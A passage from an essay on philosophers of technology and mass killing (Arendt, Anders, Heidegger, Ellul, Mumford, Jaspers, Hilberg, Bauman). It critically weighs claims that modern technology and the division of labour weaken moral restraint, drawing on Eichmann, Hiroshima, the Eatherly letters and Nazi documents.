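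Arendt knew some of this. *Life* magazine had printed extracts from the Sassen material in 1960, and her book quotes Eichmann's boast that he would leap into his grave laughing because he had five million deaths on his conscience. She put it down to bragging. She had some reason for caution, since Eichmann was speaking first to old Nazis whose respect he wanted and later to judges who could hang him. His actions during the war are better evidence, because he had no need then to explain himself to either audience. In July 1944 the Hungarian regent stopped the deportations. Eichmann kept the leaders of the Jewish Council in his office for a day so that they could not raise the alarm while his men sent off another train, with more than a thousand people from the camp at Kistarcsa. If he had only been processing orders, the regent's decision would have given him a good excuse to stop, so on this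 evidence Stangneth is right about him.

Arendt's defenders have two replies. The historian Christopher Browning thinks that the banality of evil is an important insight into many perpetrators, but that Eichmann was not one of them. In his view Eichmann fooled Arendt partly because so many people really were what he pretended to be. This saves the concept and gives up her only detailed example, so that it needs fresh evidence from other people's files. (Bauman, who built on Arendt's work, claimed that the history of the Holocaust supplies it.)

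The Arendt scholar Roger Berkowitz has made the other reply, that Arendt never described a man without convictions. On his reading, Eichmann was a joiner who needed a movement to give his life meaning, and a fanatic can be thoughtless in Arendt's sense because he follows a doctrine instead of thinking for himself. That is a fair reading of her book. But such a fanatic needs a cause more than an office, and he could have belonged to a lynch mob or a crusade. The more "thoughtless" covers him, the less it supports the detachment claim, that rational organisation is what weakens restraint.

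### Processes that nobody can call back

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt set out a worry about modern science that does not depend on Eichmann. It starts from a distinction between labour, work and action. Labour is the endless upkeep of life, such as cooking and cleaning. Work produces lasting things, such as tables and houses. Action means beginning something new among other people, as when someone founds a party or proposes a treaty. A carpenter knows when a table is finished and can break it up if it turns out badly, but someone who acts can never take the action back, and cannot know where it will lead because other people respond in their own ways. People live with this by forgiving one another for what they have done and by promising what they will do.

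Older technology was a form of work on materials that nature supplied. Arendt thought that physicists had begun to do something different, which she called acting into nature. They start natural processes that would not have happened on earth without them. Modern physics describes the universe from a point outside the earth, which lets physicists bring to earth the forces they have found there. This introduces the uncertainty of human action into the natural world, where forgiveness is no help because it applies only to people.

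She added that physicists express their results in mathematics, which hardly anyone can put into ordinary speech. Politics depends on speech. She feared that a society able to do things it cannot talk about would be at the mercy of every technically possible device, "no matter how murderous it is". In the book she proposed only "to think what we are doing".

Soldiers had traditionally risked their lives for a people or a city that would outlive them. Arendt argued in a 1954 article that nuclear weapons make such courage meaningless, because no one may be left to survive the brave man. In drafts for an unfinished introduction to politics, she also distinguished destroying things from destroying a world. People can rebuild houses that others have burned, but if a whole people dies, everyone else also loses its way of seeing the world.

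The hydrogen bomb is a good example of acting into nature. In March 1954 an American bomb at Bikini exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted, and fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the break with earlier technology is less sharp than Arendt thought. A landowner who released some rabbits in Australia in 1859 started a natural process without modern physics, and nobody has managed to reverse it. Nuclear chain reactions have also occurred naturally. French scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium at Oklo in Gabon had sustained one about two billion years ago. Arendt's remedy, making and keeping promises, has also worked better than her argument suggests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised in 1963 to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere and kept their promise. This prevented them from adding more fallout, though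 it could not undo what they had already released.

### Anders and the Promethean gap

Anders begins *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956, with a diary entry from California. At a technology museum in 1942, a friend had lowered his eyes in front of the machines and put his hands behind his back, as though ashamed of how clumsy they were by comparison. Anders called this Promethean shame, after the Titan in Greek myth who gave people fire. He attributed this shame to what he called the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for.

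In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) lists the mismatches Anders found. People make more than they can imagine, do more than they can feel, and know more than their conscience can deal with. Their bodies are also a poor match for their machines. Anders thought each human faculty has its own capacity and stretches to a different degree. Factories and laboratories can increase what people produce almost without limit, but imagination stretches only a little and feeling hardly at all.

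In his 1957 essay *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders wrote that a person can repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine the murder of ten, but that "to destroy a hundred thousand people causes no difficulties whatsoever". He concluded that larger crimes meet less resistance than small ones, because the murderer of one man has to overcome pity or disgust, while destroying a whole city does not arouse those feelings. He called such deeds supraliminal, borrowing from the psychology of perception, in which a subliminal stimulus is one too weak to notice. A supraliminal deed is too big to notice, like a sound too high for the human ear.

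Anders adds the division of labour in *Reflections on the H Bomb*, part of the book's last essay that appeared in the American magazine *Dissent*. He imagines that the bomb has gone off after a chain of events with so many links that no single one was decisive. Each participant saw only his own job and did it conscientiously, and officials left the weighing of gains and losses to calculating machines. Everyone has a good conscience because no step required them to use it. Anders compares blaming such a participant to calling a hand cowardly. He called the result "infernal innocence" and believed that it explained Hitler's exterminations as well as the bomb. In a footnote, he insists that he is not excusing the German crimes.

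This is the most radical form of the detachment claim, and it combines the effects of a crime's size and of the division of labour, which can occur separately. A lone man who poisons a reservoir commits an enormous crime with no division of labour. A firing squad divides the labour of killing a single prisoner, sometimes with a blank cartridge in one of the rifles. If size is what numbs people, the poisoner should feel almost nothing, and if division does it, the members of the squad should be untroubled. Anders gives no way to tell the two effects apart, though psychologists later ran experiments on both. Size is also a problem for his explanation of the camps, because although six million deaths are beyond anyone's imagination, each guard faced only the people who had just got off the train.

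Anders exaggerated on purpose, and *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* counts exaggeration among his philosophical methods. Readers therefore have to decide how literally he meant each sentence.

### Blindness to apocalypse

If people cannot imagine a catastrophe, they will not fear it enough to prevent it. Anders called this blindness to apocalypse. In *Commandments* he described the 1950s as an age of inability to fear, in reply to commentators who called it an age of fear. He partly blamed specialisation. People had learned that every problem belongs to some department, so they left the bomb to politicians and generals and felt no need to worry about what they were not allowed to meddle with. But the politicians and generals could not imagine the end of the world any better than a grocer could. Anders thought that nobody could be an expert in this, and that everyone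 had the same right and duty to object.

Familiar words made the blindness worse. Anders complained about a hydrogen bomb test named "Operation Grandpa", and he thought "experiment" was the wrong word for any test whose effects escaped the laboratory and reached Japanese fishermen. He even refused to call the bomb a weapon, because a weapon is a means, and a means drops away once it has achieved its end. The bomb's effects would exceed any end a government could have and destroy that end along with everything else.

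The argument holds for an all-out nuclear war but not for Hiroshima. The American government wanted Japan to surrender and used two bombs to achieve this, and Japan then surrendered. Anders said of deterrence that there had never been an article whose whole use consisted in not being used. But many things come close, such as a fire extinguisher or a bank vault lock that no thief ever tries. Deterrence may well be reckless, but showing that requires estimating how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did. Anders considered such discussions a symptom of the blindness and told his readers to sabotage them.

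He was more perceptive about disarmament. Even if every government destroyed its bombs, he wrote, people would still know how to make them, and nobody can destroy a blueprint. Humanity would have to decide again every day not to use what it could always rebuild. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed this view of knowledge in 1995, arguing that designing warheads depends on skills that experienced people pass on in person, so the ability could fade if a generation of designers retired without successors. Rebuilding would then be slower and less certain, but hardly impossible, since the first designers had no one to teach them.

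Anders's remedy was to train the imagination, through something like spiritual exercises, until it caught up with what people can do. He admitted that it might not stretch that far but thought one had to try anyway. He also adapted Kant's moral law to technology, arguing that people should own and use only those things whose built-in maxims they could accept as their own. He thought an official in the atomic field who examined his own heart would find little evil there, but would be shocked if he examined his instruments in the same way. This argument poses some difficulty for the view that technology is neutral when the object is a hydrogen bomb, which has a limited range of uses, but less when it is a railway.

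### The Hiroshima pilot

In June 1959 Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former Air Force major in a veterans' hospital at Waco, Texas. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly had flown the weather plane ahead to Hiroshima and reported that the sky was clear enough to bomb. According to Barnes & Noble's description of *Burning Conscience*, the published edition of their letters, he had not known what his all-clear implied. In the first letter, which circulates in a translation titled *Guenther Anders on the consequences of a technologically fully integrated world*, Anders wrote that technology had made it possible to become "guiltless guilty", because people could now be slotted like cogs into actions whose effects they did not see and would not have agreed to. He regarded Eatherly as a forerunner, since the same thing could happen to anyone.

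The letters appeared in English as Eatherly and Anders (1962), *Burning Conscience*. In a foreword, the journalist Robert Jungk tells the story as Eatherly's defenders understood it. In this account, Eatherly refused to be celebrated as a hero. He had nightmares of burning faces, sent banknotes to Hiroshima in envelopes, and tried to kill himself in 1950. In 1953 he forged a cheque for a small amount, and he later held up cashiers without taking any money. Jungk believed that Eatherly wanted to discredit the war hero he was supposed to be and to get the punishment nobody would give him. The authorities sent him to hospital, where doctors treated him with insulin. Bertrand Russell wrote in the preface that the world had been ready to honour Eatherly for the massacre and turned against him when he repented.

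On this reading, Eatherly committed his crimes because he could not repent a hundred thousand deaths, but a court could deal with a smaller offence. Anders thought that Eatherly's failure to cope was a sign of moral health and that the men who coped were the ones to worry about. In a letter to President Kennedy, he described Eatherly as the opposite of Eichmann, because Eichmann hid behind the machinery and Eatherly saw it as a threat to his conscience.

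Other writers disputed nearly all of this. The Spectator (1962) remarked that philosophy like Anders's belonged more in pulpits than in schools of logic. In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the American journalist William Bradford Huie argued that Eatherly's remorse was largely a story that he and sympathetic reporters had built up years later. Eatherly had been far from the city when the bomb fell. Jungk had written that Eatherly left the country in 1947 in disgust at its politics, but Huie connected him with a scheme by American adventurers against the government of Cuba. Ronnie Dugger's biography *Dark Star* (1967) was much more sympathetic.

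Jungk's foreword itself gives readers reason to be careful. He reports that Eatherly had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after thirteen months of patrols over the South Pacific, so Eatherly had already broken down once under the strain of war before he heard of Hiroshima. Jungk also mentions a rumour that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery. The man had in fact become director of a chocolate factory, but Jungk calls the rumour "more true than reality". This makes him a weak source for the story about envelopes of banknotes. Eatherly was plainly ill and unhappy, and he may well have felt guilty, but nobody can now establish how far Hiroshima caused his illness.

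Even if Jungk was right in every detail, his account makes Eatherly the only man on either atomic raid who behaved like this. Paul Tibbets, who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, said all his life that he had no regrets, because he believed the bomb had shortened the war and saved lives. Whether or not he was right, a man who thinks he did the right thing will feel no remorse however well his imagination works. Anders would attribute Tibbets's calm to the Promethean gap, but it is not evidence that the deed was too large for him to feel.

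### The letter to Eichmann's son

Anders published *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We Sons of Eichmann") in 1964 as an open letter urging Klaus Eichmann to break with his father, but his main message was for everybody else. Rightsdesk's *We sons of Eichmann*, an entry in the publisher's rights catalogue, summarises that message as the claim that everyone is a son or daughter of the world of Eichmann, because anyone may function as a wheel in machinery whose workings they cannot imagine. In the passages Liessmann quotes, Anders calls two things monstrous: the industrial extermination of millions, and the fact that people undertook it "like any other" work. He feared a coming technical totalitarianism in which human beings would exist only as parts of the machinery or as its raw material.

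Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* presents Anders's argument as a complement to Arendt's. Anders used the word "mediality" for the devices and chains of command that come between a person and the results of his acts. But the two disagreed about guilt. Arendt thought that anyone can stop and think, so people are responsible when they fail to. Anders believed that all humans share the same limits of imagination. If he is right, it is hard to explain why some people refused to take part, since their imaginations were presumably as limited as everyone else's. Arendt could say that they had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves as murderers, which they could answer without imagining a million deaths.

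Eichmann was also a poor choice for Anders's purpose, because he had inspected the killing and did not need to imagine it. He told the court that he had seen the gas vans at Chelmno and a mass shooting near Minsk, and that they had upset him. He then went back to his desk and sent more trains. The letter fits the clerk in the railway timetable office much better, since he never saw what happened to the people on the trains.

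### Twin events?

Anders wrote that anyone who merely gasps at Auschwitz and Hiroshima, as if they were erratic episodes, has given up on understanding them. Pollmann explains in *The Second Death* that Anders regarded them as "twin events" that shared a type of activity, in which the division of labour keeps people from seeing the final result of their work. Anders wrote that the staff of the extermination camps had worked rather than acted. He also placed the events in a sequence, in which all men were once mortal, all men became exterminable in the camps, and mankind as a whole has been exterminable since the bomb. If mankind dies, the dead will die a second time, because nobody will be left to remember them.

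Critics object that this ignores a real difference. The Nazis meant to kill every Jew they could reach, and no surrender could have saved the victims. The American government attacked a country it was at war with and stopped when that country surrendered. One can think the bombing of Hiroshima was a terrible crime and still see that those who ordered it did not want to exterminate the Japanese people. The two can look alike to someone who studies how the killing was organised but ignores its purpose.

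Anders knew that Auschwitz and Hiroshima were different. Liessmann quotes him as saying that Auschwitz was "morally incomparably more terrible", because the killers there were close to their victims and there was room for sadism, hatred and careerism. Hiroshima was worse in another sense, because a few men who felt nothing for the people below killed a city in an instant. Thinking of the future, he even called the camps "harmless" compared with a modern rocket base, though he added that he could hardly write the word. As a comparison of destructive capacity, this is correct. But his concession that there was hatred at Auschwitz refutes the claim that one structure explains both events, because the division of labour was supposed to have made hatred unnecessary.

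Pollmann finds the same ambivalence in Anders's speeches to West German students in 1959. Anders told them that the threat of nuclear war had turned the earth into a concentration camp without an exit, yet he hardly mentioned the murder of the Jews in a lecture on responsibility. Less than a year earlier, a court in Ulm had begun trying members of a Nazi killing squad who had murdered more than 5,000 Jewish men, women and children in the borderland of East Prussia and Lithuania. The judges accepted a plea of divided responsibility and convicted the defendants only as accessories, although they had killed people standing in front of them. A defence lawyer could easily use Anders's argument that a participant can no more have a conscience than a hand can. Anders did not intend this use, and his footnote on the German crimes shows that he saw the danger.

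### Anders in English

English readers long had only fragments of Anders's work. Harold Marcuse, a historian at UC Santa Barbara and Herbert Marcuse's grandson, lists two extracts in *Dissent* from 1956, an essay on Beckett, and a version of the letter to Eichmann's son translated from Spanish. *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (Progressive Geographies, 2025) reprints the University of Minnesota Press's announcement of the book's first English translation, scheduled for December 2025. Christopher John Müller translated the book and edited it with Christian Dries. It covers the 1956 volume; Anders published a second in 1980.

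The translation has been warmly received. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) included it and judged its analysis more penetrating than anything now being written about artificial intelligence. Pollmann, who took part in an online symposium on the translation, reports in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that Anders told Herbert Marcuse the book was "cobbled together".

Dawsey, who admires Anders and writes for a socialist magazine, has been his most searching critic. Anders thought it absurd to treat the atom bomb as one problem for the middle class and another for the proletariat, since it would kill both. Dawsey objects that this blames mechanisation instead of capitalism, and he asks who is supposed to resist if the defect lies in being human. A non-Marxist can see the difficulty too. Everyone may be a victim of the bomb, but few people decide whether to build one,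 and Anders's constant "we" covers both groups. Arendt had met the same habit in Germans who declared after the war that they were all guilty, and she answered that where all are guilty, no one is.

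## Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford: technology as a system that sets its own direction

Anders's "we" referred to people, whereas Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford blamed technology itself, or a system so large that it hardly matters who is in charge of it. They are the main sources for the essence claim, that destructiveness belongs to modern technology as such, although each meant something different by "technology" and Mumford exempted a good part of it.

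### Heidegger: the world as stock

Arendt, Anders, Marcuse and Jonas all studied under Heidegger. In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, he called the ordinary view of technology, as a means to an end and something that people do, correct but shallow. He said that people who call technology neutral are the most completely in its power, because they never look for its essence, which is "by no means anything technological". He meant that people must already see the world in a particular way before they think of building a power station.

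Heidegger called this way of seeing *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". William Lovitt, who translated *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, warns readers not to picture a frame, because the word suggests a summons that gathers things up and orders them for use. Things seen this way become "standing-reserve", or stock. A river becomes a source of water pressure for turbines, and a forest becomes a supply of pulp. People become stock too, as in the phrase "human resources". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of people taking a holiday to "recharge" their batteries so that they can work harder when they come back.

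Heidegger thought nobody had chosen enframing and nobody could abolish it by deciding to. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) called enframing "the danger". His main concern was that people might forget things had ever appeared to them in any other way; explosions concerned him less.

Many people will recognise the attitude Heidegger described, of treating everything as stock, but his claim that it is modern is harder to accept. He contrasted the modern farm with the peasant, who sows the seed and leaves it to grow. Yet in the second century BC, Cato the Elder's manual on farming advised Roman landowners to sell off worn-out oxen, old tools and old slaves. Cato already treated people as stock, though the most advanced machinery on his farms was the olive press.

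### The Bremen comparison

Heidegger had tried out these ideas in December 1949, in four lectures in Bremen, while he was under a teaching ban because of his Nazi past. In the second lecture, which appears in English in Heidegger (2012), *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, he follows a chain of demands from the soil to its ore, from the ore to uranium, and from uranium to atomic energy and destruction. Farming had joined the chain, he said. It was now a mechanised food industry, "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers, the starving of countries by blockade and the production of hydrogen bombs. (The Soviet blockade of Berlin had ended that May. Nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb.)

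A reader, Heinly, and a reviewer, Gordon, disagreed in an exchange of letters about whether Heidegger had tried to hide the sentence. It is missing from the 1953 lecture, which reworks the same material. Gordon thought Heidegger might have suppressed it, but admitted that nobody has established why it is missing. The German philosopher Wolfgang Schirmacher quoted it in a book in 1983, seven years after Heidegger's death, but the Bremen lectures did not appear in full until 1994. According to *Constellating Technology*, Heidegger repeated the Bremen series in Baden-Baden three months later and gave part of it, including the second lecture, again in Munich, so he was not trying to hide the lecture as a whole.

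Gordon objected above all to the phrase about producing corpses, because it describes murder as a process that needs only a factory, with no murderer or victim. The sentence mentions neither Germans nor Jews. He added that mechanised farming keeps millions of people alive. Vadén (2014), in *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, similarly complains that the genocide gets lost like a drop in the sea, but considers the passage a good short statement of Heidegger's view of technology.

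An essence present in both a wheat field and a gas chamber cannot explain why one feeds people and the other kills them. This holds even if, as a defender can say, "the same in essence" does not mean equally bad, and Heidegger was only describing how farmers and camp commandants look at what is in front of them. Enframing also does not fit the gas chamber very well, and it describes a slave-labour camp better. An owner keeps stock in order to use it, but the SS killed most of the people it sent to the extermination camps within hours, including many whom German factories could have used.

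Heidegger also had personal reasons to prefer an account in which no one was to blame. He became rector of Freiburg University in April 1933, and The New York Review of Books quotes him telling students that the Führer "himself and he alone is German reality and its law". He resigned a year later but stayed in the Nazi party until 1945. *Introduction to Martin Heidegger's "The German Student as Worker"* finds in his private notebooks, which began to appear in 2014, the belief that National Socialism had a pivotal part in moving Europe towards a new beginning. When the movement disappointed him, Gordon reports, he decided that it too had succumbed to industrial efficiency, and he blamed Jews for helping to spread the "empty rationality" of the age. So in his account the victims had helped to spread the way of thinking that killed them. His record doesn't prove that enframing is a useless concept,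 and his Jewish students had learned a good deal from him, but it is a good reason not to take his word for what the camps had in common with mechanized farming.

### Ellul: the one best way

Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux, had no such past and wrote much more concretely. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. Machines are only a small part of it. Technique also includes a police punched-card index, vocational guidance, propaganda and a surgical team's routine. The idea is close to Weber's rationalisation, but Weber thought that different fields could become rational in different directions, whereas Ellul thought that they all locked together into one system. He considered it useless to blame capitalism, since communists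 criticised capitalists mainly for holding back technical progress.

Ellul summed up technique in the phrase "the one best way". Once engineers have measured the alternatives, he argued, nobody really chooses between them, any more than people choose whether four is greater than three. Someone who prefers a traditional or kinder method loses to competitors who use the efficient one.

He also thought technique grows almost by itself, which he called self-augmentation. He held that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it tends to grow geometrically. Methods combine, so each new one adds to what people can do with all the others. Ten methods can be paired in 45 ways and twenty in 190, though most of the pairs will be useless. Methods also cause problems that call for further methods. Ellul's example is the waste-disposal unit in a kitchen sink, which saves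 housework but pollutes the river, so somebody has to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. Thousands of people contribute small improvements, and nobody directs the whole. He noted that researchers in five countries had reached nearly the same point in atomic physics by 1939.

Ellul thought it was a confusion to reply, as people usually do, that we can keep the good uses of a technique and drop the bad ones. He argued that a man who runs over his neighbour is committing a crime, which is not what the car is for, but police who watch innocent people are using their methods as intended, because they cannot be sure of catching criminals unless they know about everybody. He therefore expected democracies as well as dictatorships to become national concentration camps, though without the suffering that the term implies.

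Ellul applied the same reasoning to the atomic bomb, arguing that research had to pass through it because a bomb is simpler to make than an atomic engine. But Enrico Fermi's group ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb, and reactors produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Canada and Japan have since built nuclear power stations and no bombs of their own. Ellul could answer that these countries drew on research that the American military had paid for. But he conceded that a state with no interest in war would not have spent so much on the atom, and that all atomic research would have halted without the money, which means that the bomb depended on a political decision.

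Ellul denied that politics steers technique because, he argued, when a government interferes for moral or sentimental reasons, the effect is negative or nil, and when it interferes successfully, it is using a political technique. Under this argument, no possible case could count as politics steering technique. For example, an American law of 1852 made steamboat owners install safer boilers. Ellul could explain this apparent political victory over engineering habits by saying that a safer boiler is simply better technique. He even allowed that people may abandon a method that turns out to be harmful, and counted this too as an improvement in technique.

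The comparison with three and four is also misleading because methods, unlike numbers, can be ranked by more than one measure. The fastest route for a new road may not be the cheapest, and a third route may be the safest. Engineers can find the best one only after someone has decided how much time, money and lives each count. Ellul nearly admits this when he mentions manufacturers who gave up a very productive system for a steadier one that produced less per worker. He says they were still looking for efficiency, but they had changed what they meant by it.

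His argument from competition is much better. He wrote that only a technical force can oppose a technical force, so a country that declines an effective weapon may be at the mercy of one that adopts it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe later developed this into an account of how rivalry selects technologies. It explains why governments often build things that none of them wants, without assuming that technology has an essence. It also implies that the pressure should ease when rivals are few or can check on each other's promises, and that politics does matter in those cases.

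Ellul wrote about technique as though it were alive, at one point calling it a blind force that sees more clearly than the best human minds. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, recalls that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of what Ellul said but complained that Ellul had turned technology into Frankenstein's monster. In the foreword to the 1964 American edition, Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He wrote that his forecast was only a probability and "may be proved false by events". It would fail if a general war destroyed technological society, if enough people became aware of the threat and asserted their freedom, or if God intervened. The book itself is less modest and announces that the victory of technique is already secure.

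### Mumford: a machine made of people

Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines, doubted that the problem was modern. He argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics is small in scale and relies on skill. A potter or a farmer directs the work, even when using a machine. It is weak but durable, and it continued in villages even under tyrants. Authoritarian technics began in the Near East around the fourth millennium BC, when kings used writing, astronomy and forced labour to organise thousands of people for a single purpose.

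In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), Mumford called such an organisation a megamachine. Its parts were people whom overseers had made specialised and replaceable, and it existed before engineers had much real machinery. It built the pyramids as a labour force and destroyed cities as an army. Mumford's account agrees with Weber, who thought discipline came before gunpowder, but not with Heidegger and Ellul, who both thought modern technology had broken with everything earlier.

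The old megamachine was seriously weakened by lost messages and disobedient people. Mumford thought that automation was removing this human resistance. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, rockets and computers the pyramid builders of the present, driven by compulsions as irrational as those of the pharaohs. But authority now lay in the system itself, which he called "this Pentagon of power", so there was no pharaoh to defy, and even the system's managers and scientists were trapped in it. Ordinary people put up with this, he argued, in return for a "magnificent bribe" of abundant food, transport, medicine and entertainment, provided that they took what the system supplied and asked for nothing else.

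Some of this is very perceptive. Soldiers and clerks who refuse orders have often been the last safeguard against a criminal ruler, and replacing them with machines removes that safeguard. The parallel with Egypt is weaker. Archaeologists excavating the town where builders of the Giza pyramids lived found that at least some of them ate plenty of meat and had their own tombs near the king's, so coercion probably doesn't fully explain their work. Later pharaohs also went back to much smaller pyramids, which doesn't fit well with the idea that rulers of such systems feel compelled to extend them.

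Authoritarian technics can also do more good than democratic ones. A city's water supply is large, standardised and centrally controlled, and it saves people from the cholera they might catch from a village well. Mumford would have said that he wanted to reform such systems rather than abolish them. His hero was the astronaut John Glenn, who took over the controls when his capsule's automatic system failed. Glenn could do this only because engineers had chosen to build a capsule that allowed manual control. Mumford expressly offered his essay as a warning, not a prediction, so he held the essence claim only about authoritarian technics, and even there he thought people could still cut the system back.

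### Jaspers: room for a decision

Karl Jaspers had been Arendt's teacher and, until the Nazi years, Heidegger's friend. The regime forced him out of his post in 1937 because his wife was Jewish. He too distrusted technological civilisation, but in *The Future of Mankind*, his book on the atomic bomb, he wrote as though people still had to decide what to do. MacMillen (2024), in *The Cloud of Technique*, quotes his view that purely political thinking "is at a loss in extremities". Jaspers thought politics needed guidance from something above it, which he called the suprapolitical and found in moral conviction and the readiness to make sacrifices. He held that everyone in a democracy, not just an elite, has to help take care of the whole. He also distrusted politicians who preach morality without setting an example.

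Jaspers saw totalitarian rule as a second threat to humanity, alongside the bomb, and thought that free people might have to risk a nuclear war to resist it. Readers may well find this reckless, but he at least treated it as a choice that somebody would be responsible for.

MacMillen presents Jaspers and Ellul as allies, and both did want a change of culture. But Jaspers thought that changed individuals could change what governments do, whereas Ellul wrote that individual acts do not at present influence political mechanisms at all. The test-ban treaty of 1963 fits Jaspers's view better. It also suggests that he asked for too much, because ordinary diplomacy produced it, with some help from parents worried about fallout in milk, and it did not require mankind to undergo a conversion first.

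### Can anything count against the essence claim?

No event could refute Heidegger, because he was describing how things appear to modern people and made no forecasts. Ellul did make forecasts, and he invited readers to show that his facts were wrong. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, one of his claims is that technique lacks feedback and cannot yet control its own errors. This claim is quite easy to test. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and from 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, although the gases were cheap and worked very well. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Governments have done much worse at controlling carbon dioxide, so Ellul was right about some errors. But since some errors are corrected and others are not, the essence of technique does not determine whether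 correction happens.

Ashcroft's doubt about whether dishwashers and vaccines have anything in common is a weaker objection than it looks. As she explains on the Blog of the APA, these writers used "technology" to mean a single, distinctively modern practice that produces devices, rather than the devices themselves. They could therefore say that engineers design a dishwasher and a hydrogen bomb in the same spirit. But whatever the two have in common cannot be what makes the bomb dangerous, since dishwashers are not dangerous.

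Her observation that politics did not give way to totalitarianism is harder to answer. According to Ashcroft, the critics believed that behind their rivalry, East and West were both moving towards the triumph of technology. But the two sides fared differently. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history and collapsed in 1989. South Korea became a democracy while it was becoming one of the most technically advanced countries, and North Korea, which has far less advanced technology, remains one of the most totalitarian states. China combines advanced technology with one-party rule, but the party was in power long before it had the technology.

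Ellul might reply that he had predicted a comfortable kind of control that people would hardly notice. He was right about the files, since democratic governments now hold or can obtain records on nearly everyone. But what the police may do with those records still depends on courts and elections, and it varies a great deal between countries that buy much the same equipment. If "concentration camp" also describes a society in which people can sue the police and vote out the government, the term would seem to cover almost any society.

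A more interesting defence is that the warnings worked. Ashcroft thinks it likely that stories of technological catastrophe helped people notice environmental dangers, although she suspects they may also have distorted how people think about those dangers. Mumford would have been delighted to prevent what he described, and Ellul hoped to alert his readers. But if readers heeded the warnings and changed what happened, technology was not setting its own direction.

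## The evidence from the history of the Holocaust

Raul Hilberg, an American historian, studied under Franz Neumann, who had been Marcuse's superior in wartime intelligence. Neumann had described the Nazi state as four hierarchies that bargained with one another: the civil service, the army, industry and the party. Hilberg used captured German files to find out what each hierarchy had contributed to the murder of the Jews. His *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) was the first comprehensive history of the subject, and both Arendt and Bauman relied on it.

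Hilberg found that German officials had worked in stages, beginning with the definition of their victims. In April 1933 a regulation classed anyone with a single Jewish grandparent as "non-Aryan", so that ministries would know whom to dismiss. Expropriation followed, through forced sales of businesses, special taxes and blocked bank accounts. In occupied Poland the Germans then concentrated Jews in ghettos. Killing came last. Mobile squads killed Jews where they found them, and trains carried others to death camps. Each stage made the next one easier. A tax office could not seize Jewish property until a lawyer had decided who was a Jew, and the police could fill a train much faster once Jews were confined to a ghetto near a station.

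This work had no central agency and no budget of its own. Finance officials, railwaymen and municipal clerks did it as an extension of their usual jobs. Hilberg concluded that the machinery of destruction was "structurally no different from organized German society as a whole". He also wrote that the fate of European Jewry was sealed when a civil servant drafted that first definition, but this judgment relies on hindsight. Several American states had legal definitions of race at the time and did not go on to exterminate anyone, and until 1941 German policy was mainly to make Jews leave.

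### Bauman: a necessary condition

Bauman, in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), turned Hilberg's findings into a theory. He thought the Holocaust had revealed something that modern society was capable of all along, and he criticised sociologists for treating it as a breakdown of civilisation that more civilisation would prevent. He wrote that modern civilisation was not the Holocaust's "sufficient condition" but was "most certainly its necessary condition". He denied that bureaucracy must lead to genocide, but he held that nothing in the rules of instrumental reason forbids it and that bureaucratic culture made it more likely. In their introduction to a volume reassessing his work, Palmer and Brzeziński note that he owed a good deal to the Frankfurt School but largely avoided its Marxist explanation, and later found the same genocidal potential in communist states.

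Bauman explained the goal of the genocide by comparing the modern state to a gardener, who has a design for the whole plot, tends the plants that fit it and pulls up the rest. Pogrom mobs wanted revenge or loot and went home when they had had enough. A gardener removes weeds only because they don't belong in the plan, so he doesn't stop until they are all gone.

Most of the people who carried out the Holocaust were psychologically normal. Bauman thought that an organisation replaces its employees' moral responsibility with technical responsibility, so that they ask whether they have done the job well and leave their superiors to decide whether it should be done at all. Division of labour makes this easier because each task is so far removed from the result. Bauman compared the participants to arms factory workers who are delighted by a big new order and sincerely sad about the war in which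 their products will be used. He called such effects "moral sleeping pills" and cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in support.

The organisers benefited even from the victims' good sense. The Germans deported people from the ghettos in stages, and Jewish councils reasoned that giving up some people might save the rest. Bauman thought no pogrom could have brought about this kind of co-operation.

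### Vans, ovens and timetables

Some of the surviving paperwork closely illustrates the argument of Bauman's book. On 5 June 1942 Willy Just, a technician in the security police motor pool in Berlin, sent his superior, Walter Rauff, proposals for improving the vans in which the SS killed people with exhaust gas. Just (1942), in *The "Final Solution"*, wrote that three vans had "processed" 97,000 since December without developing any faults, apart from an explosion at Chelmno that he treated as a special case. He wanted to shorten the cargo space so that it would fill with gas more quickly. The manufacturer had warned that this would overload the front axle, but Just wrote that the load always rushed to the rear doors, which restored the balance. He also asked for a covered drain in the floor.

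Just never refers to the load as people. But he knew perfectly well what was in the vans, because he recommended leaving the lamp on at the start to deal with the screaming that always began when the doors closed in the dark. The technical language may have helped him not to dwell on this, or he may simply have written the way motor-pool technicians did. The memorandum is good evidence of how he described mass murder to a colleague, but not of what he felt about it.

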